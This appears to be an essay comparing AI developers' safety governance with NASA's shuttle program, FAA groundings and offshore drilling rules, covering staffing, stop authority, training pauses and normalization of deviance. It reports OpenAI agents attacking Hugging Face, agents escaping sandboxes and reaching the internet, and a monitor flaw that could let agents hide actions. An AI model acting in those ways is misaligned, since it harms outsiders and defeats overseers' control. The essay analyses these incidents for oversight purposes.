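An unchanged safety budget can become a much smaller share of a developer's resources as the developer grows. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge covered compute secured by July 2023, and if a developer's total compute grows tenfold, a fifth of the old amount is only 2 percent of the new one. For assurance, it is better to compare staff with the number of models that need testing. If 20 testers handle four releases a year, one after another, they have three months for each. If the company moves to 12 releases a year, the same 20 testers have one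 month for each.

Headcounts have also become harder to interpret because AI agents now do some of the testing and analysis. A team that has shrunk may check more than it used to, provided that someone checks the agents' work.

#### What developers publish

Few useful staffing figures are available. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company had once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safe systems but did not give its own count. Kokotajlo was a critic who had already left the company, and his estimate depended on which jobs he counted. It excluded most of the people who monitored ChatGPT for misuse.

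Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that their safety and alignment team had grown by 39 percent in the previous year and by another 37 percent so far that year, so it had nearly doubled. They didn't publish the team's starting size or the growth of the whole company, so readers can't tell whether the team's share of the company rose or fell.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, calls for developers to give the people responsible for serious risks enough staff, money and compute. It sets no minimum and doesn't require companies to publish the amounts. Readers would need separate figures for research, assurance and operations, including the compute each used and the number of models each covered.

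Industry is also less open than skeptics suppose. NASA's staffing was on the public record, but outsiders learned the details of maintenance spending at the Texas City refinery largely because a federal board demanded the documents after the explosion.

### Which changes are warnings

Moving safety researchers to other teams is weak evidence of trouble, because they may achieve more when they work closer to training. A sustained loss of people or compute is more worrying, especially in areas with little commercial value, so Leike's complaint about compute was a stronger warning than the end of the superalignment team. The damage from such a loss would probably appear years later, when the developer needed a method that nobody had developed.

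The lesson from industry applies best to assurance, because at an AI developer, as at NASA, a manager with a deadline controls the people judging the work. Outsiders should take notice when evaluators start reporting to the head of research, even if nobody leaves. The July merger was a warning of this kind. The August change to Preparedness was a weaker one, since the work continued and the dispute was about how OpenAI had divided it. Neither proves that anyone suppressed a finding. OpenAI has since classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability and delayed parts of its development, which probably would not have happened if its assurance function had stopped working.

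Operations staff are the closest equivalent to Texas City's operators and maintenance crews. Which department runs monitoring and security usually matters little, as long as someone answers an alert at night and knows whom to call. Cuts to these staff are a clear warning sign, because their work repeats every day and grows with the number of agents and customers. Their performance is also easier to measure than a researcher's. In July 2026, for example, a week passed between the end of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents had carried it out.

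## The power to stop: launches, certificates and training runs

Someone who answers an alert at night also needs the power to act on it. Stop authority, the power to halt a launch, a plant, a release or a training run, is usually divided among several people. A technician may be able to stop a test for an hour, while only an executive can stop the project. Whoever can order a restart can undo either decision.

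### Launches at NASA

Before each shuttle flight, NASA held readiness reviews that began with the contractors and moved up through the space centers to headquarters. At each level, a manager decided what to pass on to the next. The launch constraint on the booster joint formally barred launch, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, could waive it and did so for one flight after another. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had no system that required higher managers to consider such waivers.

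Stops worked better when nobody had discretion over them. In June 1984, computers detected a faulty engine valve and shut down Discovery's engines four seconds before its first planned lift-off, without anyone having to persuade a manager. But the computers could do this only for faults that engineers had foreseen and could measure in time, and NASA had no automatic stop based on the temperature of the booster joints.

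#### The independent technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, an engineering office that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and take over from the shuttle's managers the power to waive them. The office would also decide which events counted as anomalies, analyze hazards across the whole vehicle, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and its staff would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A manager who wanted to fly with a part that failed a requirement would then have to convince engineers who gained nothing from an on-time launch.

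In early 2005, NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, who issued warrants to senior engineers for particular systems. Michael Griffin, who became administrator that April, soon replaced the warrants with a system run through the directors of the space centers. By 2007, NASA's rules gave technical authority to engineering, safety and medical staff, whom it funded separately from the programs they checked. These staff must approve waivers of the requirements they own, and they can appeal a program manager's decision to higher management. NASA kept the separate funding and the control over waivers but dropped the single office. The administrator, who is also responsible for the agency's schedule and budget, still made the final decision.

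In June 2006, before NASA had finished writing the rules for the new arrangement, its chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery until engineers had redesigned some foam on its fuel tank. Griffin overruled them, partly because waiting would have squeezed later flights into less time. Neither man appealed, since the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July, though one safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin had judged the risk correctly. Unlike NASA's leaders in 1986, he had heard the objection and gave his reasons in public. The technical authority guaranteed its holders a hearing, but Griffin could still launch over their objections.

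### Regulators, reactors and rigs

The FAA can ground an entire aircraft type with an emergency order that takes effect immediately. An airline can challenge the order in court but normally has to obey it in the meantime. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to vouch for the 737 MAX the day before the FAA grounded it in March 2019, but the company had no formal say in the decision. In November 2020, the FAA set conditions for each aircraft's return to service. Airlines had to install the new software, separate some of the wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers. Pilots had to train in a simulator. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of certifying each new MAX as airworthy.

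Regulators sometimes act before anyone has died. In January 2013, the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after batteries failed on two aircraft. Investigators still hadn't found the cause in April, but the FAA let the 787 fly again because Boeing had enclosed the battery in a steel box that vented smoke and heat outside the plane.

Nuclear plants rely more on shutdown rules set in advance, which leave a plant manager under pressure little to decide. Each American reactor's license limits how long the reactor can run with particular safety equipment out of service. When that time runs out, operators must shut the reactor down or follow another remedy that the license permits. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, they must shut it down and can't restart it until the NRC agrees.

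Offshore drilling rules give workers more discretion. Since 2013, federal regulations have required operators to let anyone stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Operators must also name a person with "ultimate work authority", who must decide that the danger has passed or is under control before work resumes. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon already had the right to stop work under company policy. On the evening of the blowout, they saw abnormal pressure in a test of the well, but nobody there understood the test correctly, so they accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on.

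### Who advises and who decides at AI developers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, makes "recommendations to leadership", according to an update OpenAI (2025) published for that year's Paris summit. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the group can recommend a release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. The group has the final say only on whether a borderline model falls under the framework. OpenAI also asks it to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. By contrast, the Columbia board wanted an authority with no responsibility for the schedule.

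OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the company's leaders. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, stated that the committee can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even when the company's own thresholds would permit the release. The committee has real authority to stop a release, but its members are outside directors who depend on the company's staff for most of their evidence. For the European Union, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees the largest risks.

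OpenAI's rule for its most dangerous models has become less definite. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the 2023 version on the Effective Altruism Forum, if a model still scored Critical with safeguards in place, OpenAI would stop developing it until further safeguards brought the score down to High. The 2025 version lets development continue if the safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

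*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) states its conclusion in its title. That conclusion is too harsh as a description of what OpenAI does, since the company has held models back. But it is a reasonable reading of the framework's text, because the leaders who must meet the requirement also judge whether they have met it.

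Anthropic's scaling policy has given the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the company's safety official, joint responsibility for deciding whether safeguards are good enough to train or release a model. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The Trust can't stop a training run, but it can elect a majority of the directors and could choose people who would stop one. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to halt training whenever safeguards fell behind, and a pause now depends partly on whether the company has a significant lead over its competitors.

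Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, staff write a safety case for a model that reaches a dangerous capability level, and the company can make the model generally available only after a governance body finds the case adequate. An earlier version named the company's two safety councils among these bodies. This gives them a formal veto, which OpenAI's advisory group lacks, but outsiders don't know how often the councils refuse.

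METR lists conditions for halting deployment among the common elements of developers' safety policies. Under each policy, the company that wrote the conditions also decides whether a model has met them. An airline, by contrast, doesn't choose when an FAA grounding ends.

### A launch happens once

A shuttle launch has a last moment when someone can stop it. An AI model can cause harm before its developer decides whether to release it. For example, OpenAI never intended to release the research model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Employees also use new models for their own work before customers get them, sometimes giving the models access to the company's code and internal messages. After release, the developer keeps changing the model, its instructions and its tools, so the version approved in March may no longer be in use by June.

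In some ways, an AI model is easier to stop than an aircraft type. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone, whereas a grounding order leaves hundreds of aircraft stranded at airports around the world. Publishing a model's weights is like a launch, because the developer can no longer stop anyone who has downloaded them from running the model.

Stopping research jobs is harder, because many teams start them and change their code often. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents the central system of the same name that the company introduced for this in November 2026, and Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) explains how it works. Each job has an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After someone cancels a job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software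 briefly stores earlier permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

People or monitoring systems still have to decide to use the switch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's rules for this, which date from August. When monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the on-call team advised against stopping the test run and somebody would have had to argue for a halt. The company aims to send the alert itself within 30 minutes, so about an hour could pass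 between the first sign of trouble and a pause, compared with the two days that the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

The rule resembles a reactor's license limits, except that OpenAI can change it without asking anyone. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20 percent of what the monitored models used.

### What stopped in 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from working in research clusters on any job that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

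On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and paused parts of the work on it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold while staff used smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. That run restarted on August 28, four days before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the Critical level. The first selected customers got Astra on September 3.

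The September halt was broader. After a model in training gained limited internet access on September 20, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. It then had teams of agents attack its research systems. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these, tightened its network restrictions and resumed on October 1, after eleven days. It reported that the agents had found no internet route they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

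No outsider had to approve the restart, and the public learned the details three weeks later. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that neither group had verified the repairs.

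OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra when the training runs resumed. It had planned to release the model in October, and on November 18 it was still citing Astra as an example of a model it held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which a model trains) for several weeks. It has also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom reports the company's statement that it decided on this delay independently of any security incident.

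By December, OpenAI had resumed, under tighter rules, the training it had paused in August and September. Anthropic had published less about how its halts ended. Neither company had needed an outsider's permission to continue.

### Why length is a poor measure of caution

The table sets these pauses beside the groundings that followed the best-known accidents.

| Halt | Length | What stopped | Who approved the restart |
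|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle after Challenger | About 32 months | All shuttle flights | NASA |
| Shuttle after Columbia | About 29 months | All shuttle flights | NASA |
| Boeing 737 MAX in the United States | About 20 months | Passenger flights and deliveries of one aircraft family | FAA |
| OpenAI, announced August 2026 | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | OpenAI |
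| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, announced August 2026 | Several weeks for the training environments | Higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | Anthropic |

Much of the difference between OpenAI's 11-day halt and NASA's 32-month grounding after Challenger comes from how long repairs take. NASA redesigned the booster joints, added a third O-ring and heaters, and test-fired full-size boosters on the ground. OpenAI could change its network settings in an afternoon and have agents attack the new setup that night. The two organizations also work at very different speeds. At its 1985 rate of nine flights a year, NASA would have flown about 24 missions during the grounding. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so even a short halt disrupted its schedule.

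A long halt can also end too early. After the Columbia accident, an outside task group concluded that NASA had not fully met three of the 15 recommendations it was supposed to complete before flying again. NASA launched Discovery anyway in July 2005. A large piece of foam came off the fuel tank, as one had on Columbia's last flight, but it missed the shuttle. NASA then waited almost another year before the next launch.

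A short halt can still be careful. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft. It let them fly again less than three weeks later, once airlines had inspected each one under an FAA-approved procedure. The fault was narrow, inspectors could see it, and they knew what a properly fitted panel looked like.

A halt can also be limited in scope. The August pause at OpenAI covered one kind of training on some models, and Axios observed that both OpenAI and Anthropic were taking measures to slow down, but "neither is stopping". Boeing kept building the MAX for about ten months after the grounding began.

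It is better to compare halts by whether anyone stated the conditions for a restart in advance and whether someone other than the manager waiting to resume judged that the organization had met them. OpenAI's September halt does well on testing, because the company attacked its own defenses and repaired the flaws it found, but it does badly on independent judgment. The 787's return to service without a known cause for its battery failures was arguably just as uncertain technically, but the FAA made that decision rather than Boeing.

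### Is safety advice overruled without stop authority?

OpenAI's leaders stopped valuable work several times in three months, even though its Safety Advisory Group has no veto. This is evidence against a strong version of a common lesson from Challenger, that managers will overrule safety advice from people who can't stop the work. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained of losing ground to competitors because of the training pause, and of having to choose without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

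But most of these halts followed an incident. Woods observed that people listen to the safety office after an accident. In February 1986, just after the Challenger accident, NASA's managers would have accepted almost any advice about O-rings. A halt after a breach mainly shows that leaders react to breaches. Acting on a warning is harder before anything has gone wrong outside the company.

The June test run was such a case, and it doesn't fit the usual lesson either. OpenAI's on-call staff misread the danger, as the workers on the Deepwater Horizon did. No manager refused a request from them to halt the run, and a stronger veto would not have helped them.

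The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that advice can work without a veto, because OpenAI acted on its own evaluations rather than in response to a break-in. But news of the decision came on September 28, while training was still on hold after the internet breach and OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny. Anthropic's six-week delay would be even stronger evidence if it was as independent of incidents as the company says, but outsiders have only its word for that.

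The public record is also lopsided, because a company has good reasons to announce a pause and few to announce that an executive rejected a recommendation to pause. California's attorney general has described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro. Many of the 80 may have been minor, but only a few led to a publicly known halt, and outsiders cannot tell whether safety staff had asked for more halts.

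The halts therefore support a narrower lesson, that safety staff without stop authority can prevail when the company's leaders are already worried, but need that authority most when the leaders aren't. The authority protects them only if the people at the top can't easily take it back, as Griffin's decision in 2006 showed. A halt in a year without a serious incident, based only on a test result and made while a competitor was about to release a stronger model, would be good evidence against this lesson. OpenAI has not had such a year since its agents attacked Hugging Face.

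## Schedule pressure: telling erosion from reasonable change

In a year without an accident, managers mostly strengthen or weaken safety through small decisions. Someone proposes shortening a review that has found nothing for months, or starting a job before the last check is finished. Many of these proposals are sensible, because no organization can pay for every precaution and some checks are no longer useful, but dangerous cuts usually come with sensible reasons too.

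### A boundary that nobody can see

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, explained in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) why small decisions tend to add up in one direction. He pictured people at work moving around inside a space with three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

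Inside that space, people keep trying slightly different ways of doing their jobs, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for ways to save effort. These steady pressures move the organization away from bankruptcy and overwork, and over time toward the safety boundary.

A company can see bankruptcy coming in its accounts, and tired workers know that they are tired. The safety boundary is harder to see because hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, and a breach in one has no immediate effect. The boundary's position also depends on what other people are doing. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about the ship's equipment, freight and passenger numbers had all reduced its stability. Other managers had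 moved it to a harbor with a different kind of berth and put its crew under time pressure. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could see how much the others had reduced the safety margin.

The same thing could happen at an AI developer. One team might loosen a sandbox because monitors watch everything the agents do, while another cuts back monitoring because the agents are in a sandbox.

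Rasmussen doubted that bigger margins would solve the problem, because people adapt to them, as drivers may do when their cars have better brakes. Safety campaigns counter the pressure to save money and effort, but only while somebody keeps them up. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practice working near it. He thought that working close to a known boundary might be safer than keeping a large margin that shrinks unpredictably.

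On this view, a change is reasonable if it uses up spare margin that somebody has measured, and it is erosion if nobody has measured the margin. The distinction is useful but hard to apply to AI models, since developers can't yet say where the boundary lies. The model of organizational drift behind it is a diagram based on accident records, without measurements. It doesn't show how fast organizations drift or how many stop in time.

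### How damage became normal

Vaughan's account of the normalization of deviance explains why people may not notice that their standards have fallen. The shuttle was designed so that hot gas would not reach the booster seals, so the first damage was a surprise. Engineers investigated, found an explanation, made repairs and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The shuttle then came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgment. When damage recurred, it was within their experience, and slightly worse damage was only a small step beyond it. Vaughan called the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment", in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

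The paperwork changed in the same way. For the Rogers Commission, Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, went back through the readiness reviews. The review for one 1984 flight included figures for seal erosion and recorded limited concern. A review in early 1985 referred back to those figures. Later reviews noted only that erosion had happened again and was not a concern. The booster project also had not classified erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that would have brought it to Aldrich's office.

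Vaughan's explanation doesn't require anyone to break the rules or knowingly risk lives. In what Barkett and colleagues call the "amoral calculator" model, by contrast, managers weigh the danger against the benefits and go ahead. The remedies differ too, because a company can punish a calculating manager, but punishment does little about a group of conscientious people who have stopped noticing the danger.

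#### What 33 studies can show

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, reviewed research on this process in dangerous industries. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 different works and kept 33. Fourteen were about healthcare and nine about energy, chemicals and similar industries. The rest covered aviation, rail, firefighting, food production and industry in general.

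Pressure to produce, awkward procedures, poor leadership and workplace culture can encourage people to take shortcuts. When nothing bad follows, people get used to the risk and take the shortcut again, unless someone responds to a near miss. Anesthesia staff may disconnect a patient's monitors early to keep an operating room on schedule. On some railway journeys, drivers routinely travel under warning signals the whole way, so the warnings mean little to them.

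The review by Sedlar and colleagues is not strong enough evidence for Barkett and colleagues' claim that drift is built into organizations that manage risk under competition. Sedlar and colleagues searched for works that used the phrase "normalization of deviance" or a close variant, so it isn't surprising that they found the process in every industry. Most of the works relied on secondary data or discussed the concept in general terms, and one person did the coding. Sedlar and colleagues call their own framework preliminary and untested. The review provides a good list of things to look for but doesn't estimate how often shortcuts lead to accidents. Sedlar and colleagues also note that some shortcuts help patients, or bring production benefits and rarely cause serious harm.

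### The teleconference before Challenger's launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida launch site to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried about the rubber seals in their joints. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

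At about 8:45 that evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah began presenting their case by telephone to NASA managers in Florida and Alabama. The coldest seals on any previous flight had been 53 degrees. On that flight, in January 1985, hot gas had got past the first seal in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. The company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting to launch until the seals were 53 degrees or warmer.

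NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, though he knew the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Since October, he had been trying to get data on how cold rubber recovers its shape. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75 degrees. Boisjoly answered that the damage on the cold flight was much worse.

Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he couldn't recommend a launch. Mulloy then argued that the data didn't change the established reasons for flying. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall center, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues.

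They talked for about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Hardy asked for this in writing, and Kilminster sent a fax.

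#### Who had to prove what

In an ordinary readiness review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was safe to fly. Robert Lund, Morton Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told the Rogers Commission that the roles had switched without his noticing on the evening before Challenger's launch. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

Nobody could have proved the night before the launch that the seals on Challenger's boosters would fail. Feynman pointed out that five of the six field joints held the next morning, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. A seal with a one-in-ten chance of failing is far too dangerous to fly, but an engineer can't show that it will fail. The usual rule is that a launch must be shown to be safe, which would have made the missing data on cold rubber a reason to wait. Requiring proof of failure instead made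 them a reason to launch.

Mulloy's defense was that NASA's written launch criteria set no minimum temperature for the joint. He thought Thiokol was inventing a new criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that it might ground the shuttle until April. He also cited tests in which a seal had worked at 30 degrees, although these used a test device instead of a real joint. He could reasonably question the 53-degree limit, because it was the lowest temperature Thiokol had experience with, not a known point of failure. But even if the limit was too cautious, that didn't show a much colder launch was safe. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, said he could see why NASA disputed 53 degrees, but not why it would accept a launch below 40, the lowest temperature for which he understood the motor to be qualified.

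The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan puts more weight on what the managers believed, saying in Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* that they "didn't actively argue for a launch they knew was risky". Both accounts can be true, because after years of accepting damaged seals the managers found the engineers' evidence thin, and an unhappy customer made it easier to stop looking for more evidence.

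### Does drift need rules, a regulator or wreckage?

Drift can evidently happen without a written standard. NASA had no written temperature limit for the joint, and the lack of one helped Mulloy's argument. Rasmussen thought written rules were a poor guide because people almost never follow them to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working according to rules". Sedlar and colleagues also found workplaces where staff improvised because the rules were missing or unclear, and the improvisations became usual practice.

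Normalization needs an expectation to depart from, but that expectation can be informal. People at OpenAI expected a sandbox to keep agents apart from one another. When staff learned in June 2026 that agents were sharing a message board and let the test run continue, they departed from that expectation, whether or not any rule covered the case. A written standard mainly helps outsiders see the departure.

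Drift can happen with or without a regulator. Nobody regulated the shuttle, and Rasmussen's study of shipping accidents treats the authorities as part of the system that drifts. When the shipping market was depressed in the 1980s, competition made national administrations and insurers less effective checks on shipowners, and owners influenced the societies that certified their ships.

Physical failure matters little to drift, which grows while nothing goes wrong. As long as a hazard stays hidden most of the time, an AI developer can become complacent after 20 uneventful releases, just as NASA did after 24 flights, and the releases may come faster. The review by Sedlar and colleagues can't settle whether software companies drift in the same way, because it left out industries without physical danger, such as finance, where they thought the motives for cutting corners were likely to differ.

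Wreckage helps people discover the drift and stop it. Without wreckage, a company may drift much further before anyone agrees there is a problem.

### Pressure and resistance at AI developers

AI developers worry about schedules, as NASA's managers did, but they also worry about each other. If a company holds back a model for a month, a competitor may release a better one and take its customers. OpenAI has complained of losing ground during its own pauses. Sales also pay for the computers that train the next model. Safety work uses some of the same computers, so it is an obvious place to look for savings.

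A planned share sale adds a deadline. OpenAI has been preparing to offer shares to the public, and a delayed model could reduce what investors will pay. But investors also dislike lawsuits and accidents, so a sale may make executives more careful about hazards likely to become public soon. It gives them less reason to care about hazards that might appear in five years.

Barkett and colleagues think that competition among developers and rivalry between the United States and China have few precedents, in combination, outside wartime. If governments treat AI as a matter of national survival, a developer's staff can see a delay as a danger to their country. They then have a moral reason to keep to the schedule, which is harder to resist than a sales target. However, Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they treat companies and states too much alike.

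AI developers also face some resistance that NASA did not. Boisjoly and McDonald argued with their managers in private, and the public learned of their objections only after seven people had died. Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI, criticized the company publicly without waiting for a disaster, and Saunders testified to the US Senate in 2024. Former employees may exaggerate or know only part of the story, but several independent accounts of the same problem are worth taking seriously. Speaking up has drawbacks, though. A critic who resigns can no longer see what happens next, and the employees who remain know about the three dismissals at OpenAI in October.

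Published safety frameworks help because outsiders can compare one version with the next. NASA's waivers of the launch constraint were internal, and even the launch director didn't know about them.

Some developers also advertise their caution, which makes a visible retreat embarrassing. Barkett and colleagues note that safety commentary is part of some companies' commercial identity. This does discourage retreat, but probably less than it seems to, since a company that sells itself as careful also has a reason to describe a retreat as an improvement, and its staff may find it harder to believe that they are drifting.

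### The learning-or-drift test

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether changes to a company's safety policies reflect learning or drift. A company that is learning would revise its policies after new information about safety, and would refine or strengthen its capability thresholds. A company that is drifting would revise them after competitors' moves, make its procedures more permissive, and further entrench clauses that let it adjust to competitors. Barkett and colleagues call this a partial test and want researchers to apply it to many revisions over time, which they haven't yet done themselves.

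Two recent revisions show how it might work.

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Later versions allowed it, as an exception, to lower some safeguards if a competitor took serious risks without them. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, the company promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

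Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also thought that a single company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, and that governments had been slow to impose common rules. Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, and that this is when the new version releases Anthropic from it.

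Judging by its wording, the revision looks like drift. The rule on pausing became more permissive, and competitors moved from an exception to the center of the policy. The timing is harder to interpret. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month and had still not defined its next safety level, so the old pledge may have been about to become difficult to keep. The company may have learned how hard the safeguards were, or it may have given up the rule just before following it would have required a sacrifice.

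Anthropic's main argument is also hard to classify, because what competitors do affects the danger. A NASA manager couldn't have claimed that grounding the shuttle would make other people's rockets less safe. An AI developer can make a similar claim in good faith, and it might be right. But every developer can use the same argument to justify continuing because of the others. It would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance what size of lead would oblige it to pause, and how anyone could tell whether it had that lead.

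Anthropic announced the change and defended it, so the revision fits poorly with Vaughan's account of unnoticed drift, though it could still weaken safety. Its later conduct also doesn't settle whether the change was erosion or a reasonable revision. The company has since paused some training and delayed new models by six weeks, so dropping the pledge did not end its caution. METR could also check the risk reports promised in the new version.

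#### OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI, by contrast, tightened its rules. Under its August rule, a security alert leads to a pause unless staff can quickly show that it is a false alarm. By November it had added the ban on live internet access in frontier training and the safety cases for research agents.

OpenAI said it changed the rules because of its agents' behavior, and the dates fit. The August rules followed the July attack on Hugging Face, and the internet ban followed the September breach. The new alert rule also makes uncertainty a reason to stop, which restores the burden of proof that Thiokol's managers dropped. These changes count as learning under Barkett and colleagues' test.

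Critics argue that OpenAI learns too late. David Robinson objects to strengthening safeguards only as problems appear, and the company's own chronology gives his objection some support. One of its teams had noticed the message board in late May, about ten weeks before the August rules. The response looks quick if measured from the public disclosure in July, but measured from May, OpenAI changed its rules only after its agents had harmed an outsider. OpenAI replies that it does pause training and hold back models when it needs to.

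The company's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework is harder to judge than its operating rules. It began the rewrite as its models were reaching the old thresholds, which is when a company under pressure would want to move them. But OpenAI declared Astra "Critical" in September and restricted access to the model's full cyber abilities, so it didn't avoid the label by redefining it. The framework also has a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's release. Making that clause easier to use would be evidence of drift, even if the rest of the framework became stricter.

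### Where the test fails

Competitors release models so often that most policy revisions will come soon after a release. Suppose a developer has four competitors, each of which releases a major model every three months at unrelated times. Each competitor has a one in three chance of having released a model in the month before a given revision. The chance that at least one did is 1 − (2/3)^4, or about 80 percent, even if the developer never considered its competitors. To attribute permissive revisions to schedule pressure, researchers would have to show that such revisions follow releases more than 80 percent of the time, and no developer has revised its policy often enough to make that comparison reliable.

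The test also struggles with Challenger, the case that inspired the theory. NASA's growing tolerance of seal damage followed flight data and engineering analysis, not a competitor's launches, and a researcher might easily have counted that evidence as new safety information. At the teleconference, Thiokol's managers could also point to tests in which a seal had held with a large piece cut out of it. Applied mechanically, the test would have classified NASA as a learning organization until the morning of the launch.

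Researchers can tell erosion from reasonable change if they are strict about what counts as safety evidence. A safe flight or an uneventful release is weak evidence, as the rule of three shows. They should also ask what was new when the company made the change. Thiokol had run its cut-seal tests before the teleconference, and the new thing that evening was the reaction of its customer, NASA.

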